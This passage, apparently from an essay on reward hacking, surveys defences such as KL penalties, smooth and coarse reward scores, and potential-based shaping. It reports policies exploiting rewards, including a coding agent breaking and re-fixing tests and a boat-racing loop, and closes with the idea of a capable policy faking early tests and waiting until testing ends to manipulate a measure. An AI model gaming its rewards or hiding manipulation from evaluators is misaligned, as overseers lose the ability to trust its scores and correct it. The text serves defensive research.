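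However, a bounded reward combined with a KL penalty limits how much more likely training can make any answer, much as a quantilizer does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training fully maximises the penalised reward, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model, where β is the weight of the penalty. That limit is 7.4 times for β = 0.5 but 485 million times for β = 0.05, so it is useful only when the penalty is strong enough to restrict ordinary learning too.

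### Smooth scores and coarse scores

A reward with a ceiling can still jump from 0 to 1 because of one misplaced word. A reward model's Lipschitz constant is the greatest change in its output per unit change in its input. If this constant is known and small, such jumps are ruled out because small changes to an answer can change its score only slightly.

It is hard to prove that a large network's constant is small. Almost all large networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) shows that these layers can make the constant grow exponentially with depth, even when each layer's weights are strictly constrained. If each of 30 layers can double a small change, together they can multiply it by about a billion, which is too large a bound to give a useful guarantee. This is a worst-case result,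 so a particular reward model may behave much better than anyone can prove.

A smooth reward wouldn't prevent every exploit either. A reward model that gives a small bonus for each extra sentence is smooth, but a policy can still collect the bonus a hundred times by adding a hundred sentences.

Developers can instead leave the reward model unchanged and steer training away from its steep parts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, a very sharp peak in the reward is a sign that the reward model is inaccurate there, so its method biases training towards flat regions. The paper presents this as an alternative that restricts learning less than the KL penalty does.

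Coarse scores deal with small differences more directly. The Ladder used them to hide small gains on a leaderboard, and *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. A model asked to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner could correctly answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

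Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity and show that a reward model can have it while ranking every better answer above every worse one. In their analysis, true quality comes in whole steps, and the reward model adds an error smaller than half a step. Treating close scores as ties only partly fixes the problem. At the best compromise, the reward model correctly separates neighbouring quality levels 78 per cent of the time and recognises equal answers 89 per cent of the time. With only two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them makes both judgements correctly every time.

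In practice nobody knows where the thresholds belong, so the researchers estimate them. They run the reward model several times with random parts of it switched off, then group answers whose scores differ by no more than the variation between runs. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on raw scores and was often much better, although the grouped scores were slightly less accurate at separating good answers from bad.

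*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar benefit when training a model to write plausible but wrong solutions. Replacing grouped scores with raw ones lowered the average result on its in-domain tests from 34.53 to 32.34, about as much as removing the reward model altogether.

Coarse scores also give a policy less to learn from. If training compares eight answers to each question, and nine answers in ten belong to the top group, all eight will tie on 43 per cent of questions, and the policy will learn nothing from those.

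Grouping scores removes small undeserved gains, but serious hacks usually produce large ones. The proof by Viswanathan and colleagues assumes that the reward model's errors are smaller than half a step in quality, and a worthless answer that scores as excellent breaks that assumption. A verifier that only accepts or rejects already gives the coarsest possible score, yet policies still exploit its false acceptances.

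### Rewards that loops cannot inflate

Cycles become possible in training when developers reward progress as well as results. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the researchers rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

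Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with an agent on a short road. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The agent can use this loop as a money pump against the reward function, and if it repeats the loop long enough, it earns more than an agent that reaches the goal.

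*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the general remedy. The designer assigns a number, called the potential, to every state the agent can be in. The extra reward for a move is the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. On Klassen's road, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still earns a bonus of 3, but moving back now subtracts 3 from the reward, so a round trip earns no bonus.

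Potential-based bonuses along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. Traders in Hanson's market likewise pay the difference between two values of a cost function, whatever trades they make in between. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) connects potential-based rewards to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity, where a round trip takes no net energy.

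When future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the bonus becomes the new potential times γ, minus the old potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. It shifts the long-run value of every action from any state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus (apart from rescaling the original reward) can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

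The designer doesn't need to know the right potentials. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for some common learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. Bad potentials don't change the optimum, but they slow learning, much as a bad opening price in a prediction market takes time and money to correct.

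A programming agent that earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass could break the test and repair it again for another point. If the reward is instead the change in the number of passing tests, breaking the test loses the point that repairing it earns. The potential, here the number of passing tests, still counts at the end, so the designer has to give every final state the same potential. Otherwise an agent that runs out of time in a state with a high potential keeps the bonus.

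The protection covers only the bonus. Carey mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling through the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Those points came from the game's own score, so potential-based shaping would have preserved this solution, as it preserves whatever is optimal under the original reward. Shaping also doesn't help when a reward model overrates a single answer, because no loop is involved.

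Practitioners often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a simulated humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics rely on simpler bonuses. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), warns that each added reward component gives a language model something new to exploit. That is a good reason to reward an agent's progress with potential differences, which at least keep the added reward from creating a new optimum.

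### Where the comparison breaks down

A loss limit can trigger automatically in a market because an exploited market maker loses money, and its owner can see the balance fall. When a model exploits an evaluator in training, the recorded scores rise, so someone has to measure the damage separately before any limit on it can apply.

Reliably measuring whether an AI system has done its task is expensive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robots, from human observers to signals inside the robot's own network. The cheaper and more frequent the verdicts were, the weaker a high score was as evidence that the robot had done the task. Human judgments measured success most directly but cost the most. A developer can train on cheap verdicts and use a few expensive ones as a check, but that check covers only a small part of what the policy does.

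Arbitrage corrects a pool's price, but when a policy exploits a frozen reward model, the model's error remains. The policy's outputs contain evidence of that error, but someone has to read them and then update the reward model or change the reward.

The market's guarantee follows from the formula alone, so it holds against any trader, but an evaluator's accuracy before training offers no such guarantee. Suppose a judge is right about 99 per cent of a policy's ordinary answers but gives its highest scores to the other 1 per cent. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the same judge will be wrong about that answer 63 per cent of the time.

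More sophisticated calibration has the same weakness. Wan and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's errors on held-out examples to set an error margin for later predictions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against assuming that this margin still holds for answers an optimiser has searched for.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about, much as a market maker widens its spread when uncertain. This works if the estimated uncertainty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones that score too highly. It would fail if the reward model gave wrong scores with low estimated uncertainty.

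A capable enough policy might deliberately make early tests misleading. *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure. It adds that an adversary produced by the optimisation itself may not appear until the optimisation is powerful. KataGo's attackers had no reason to wait, since they earned their reward by winning as soon as they could.
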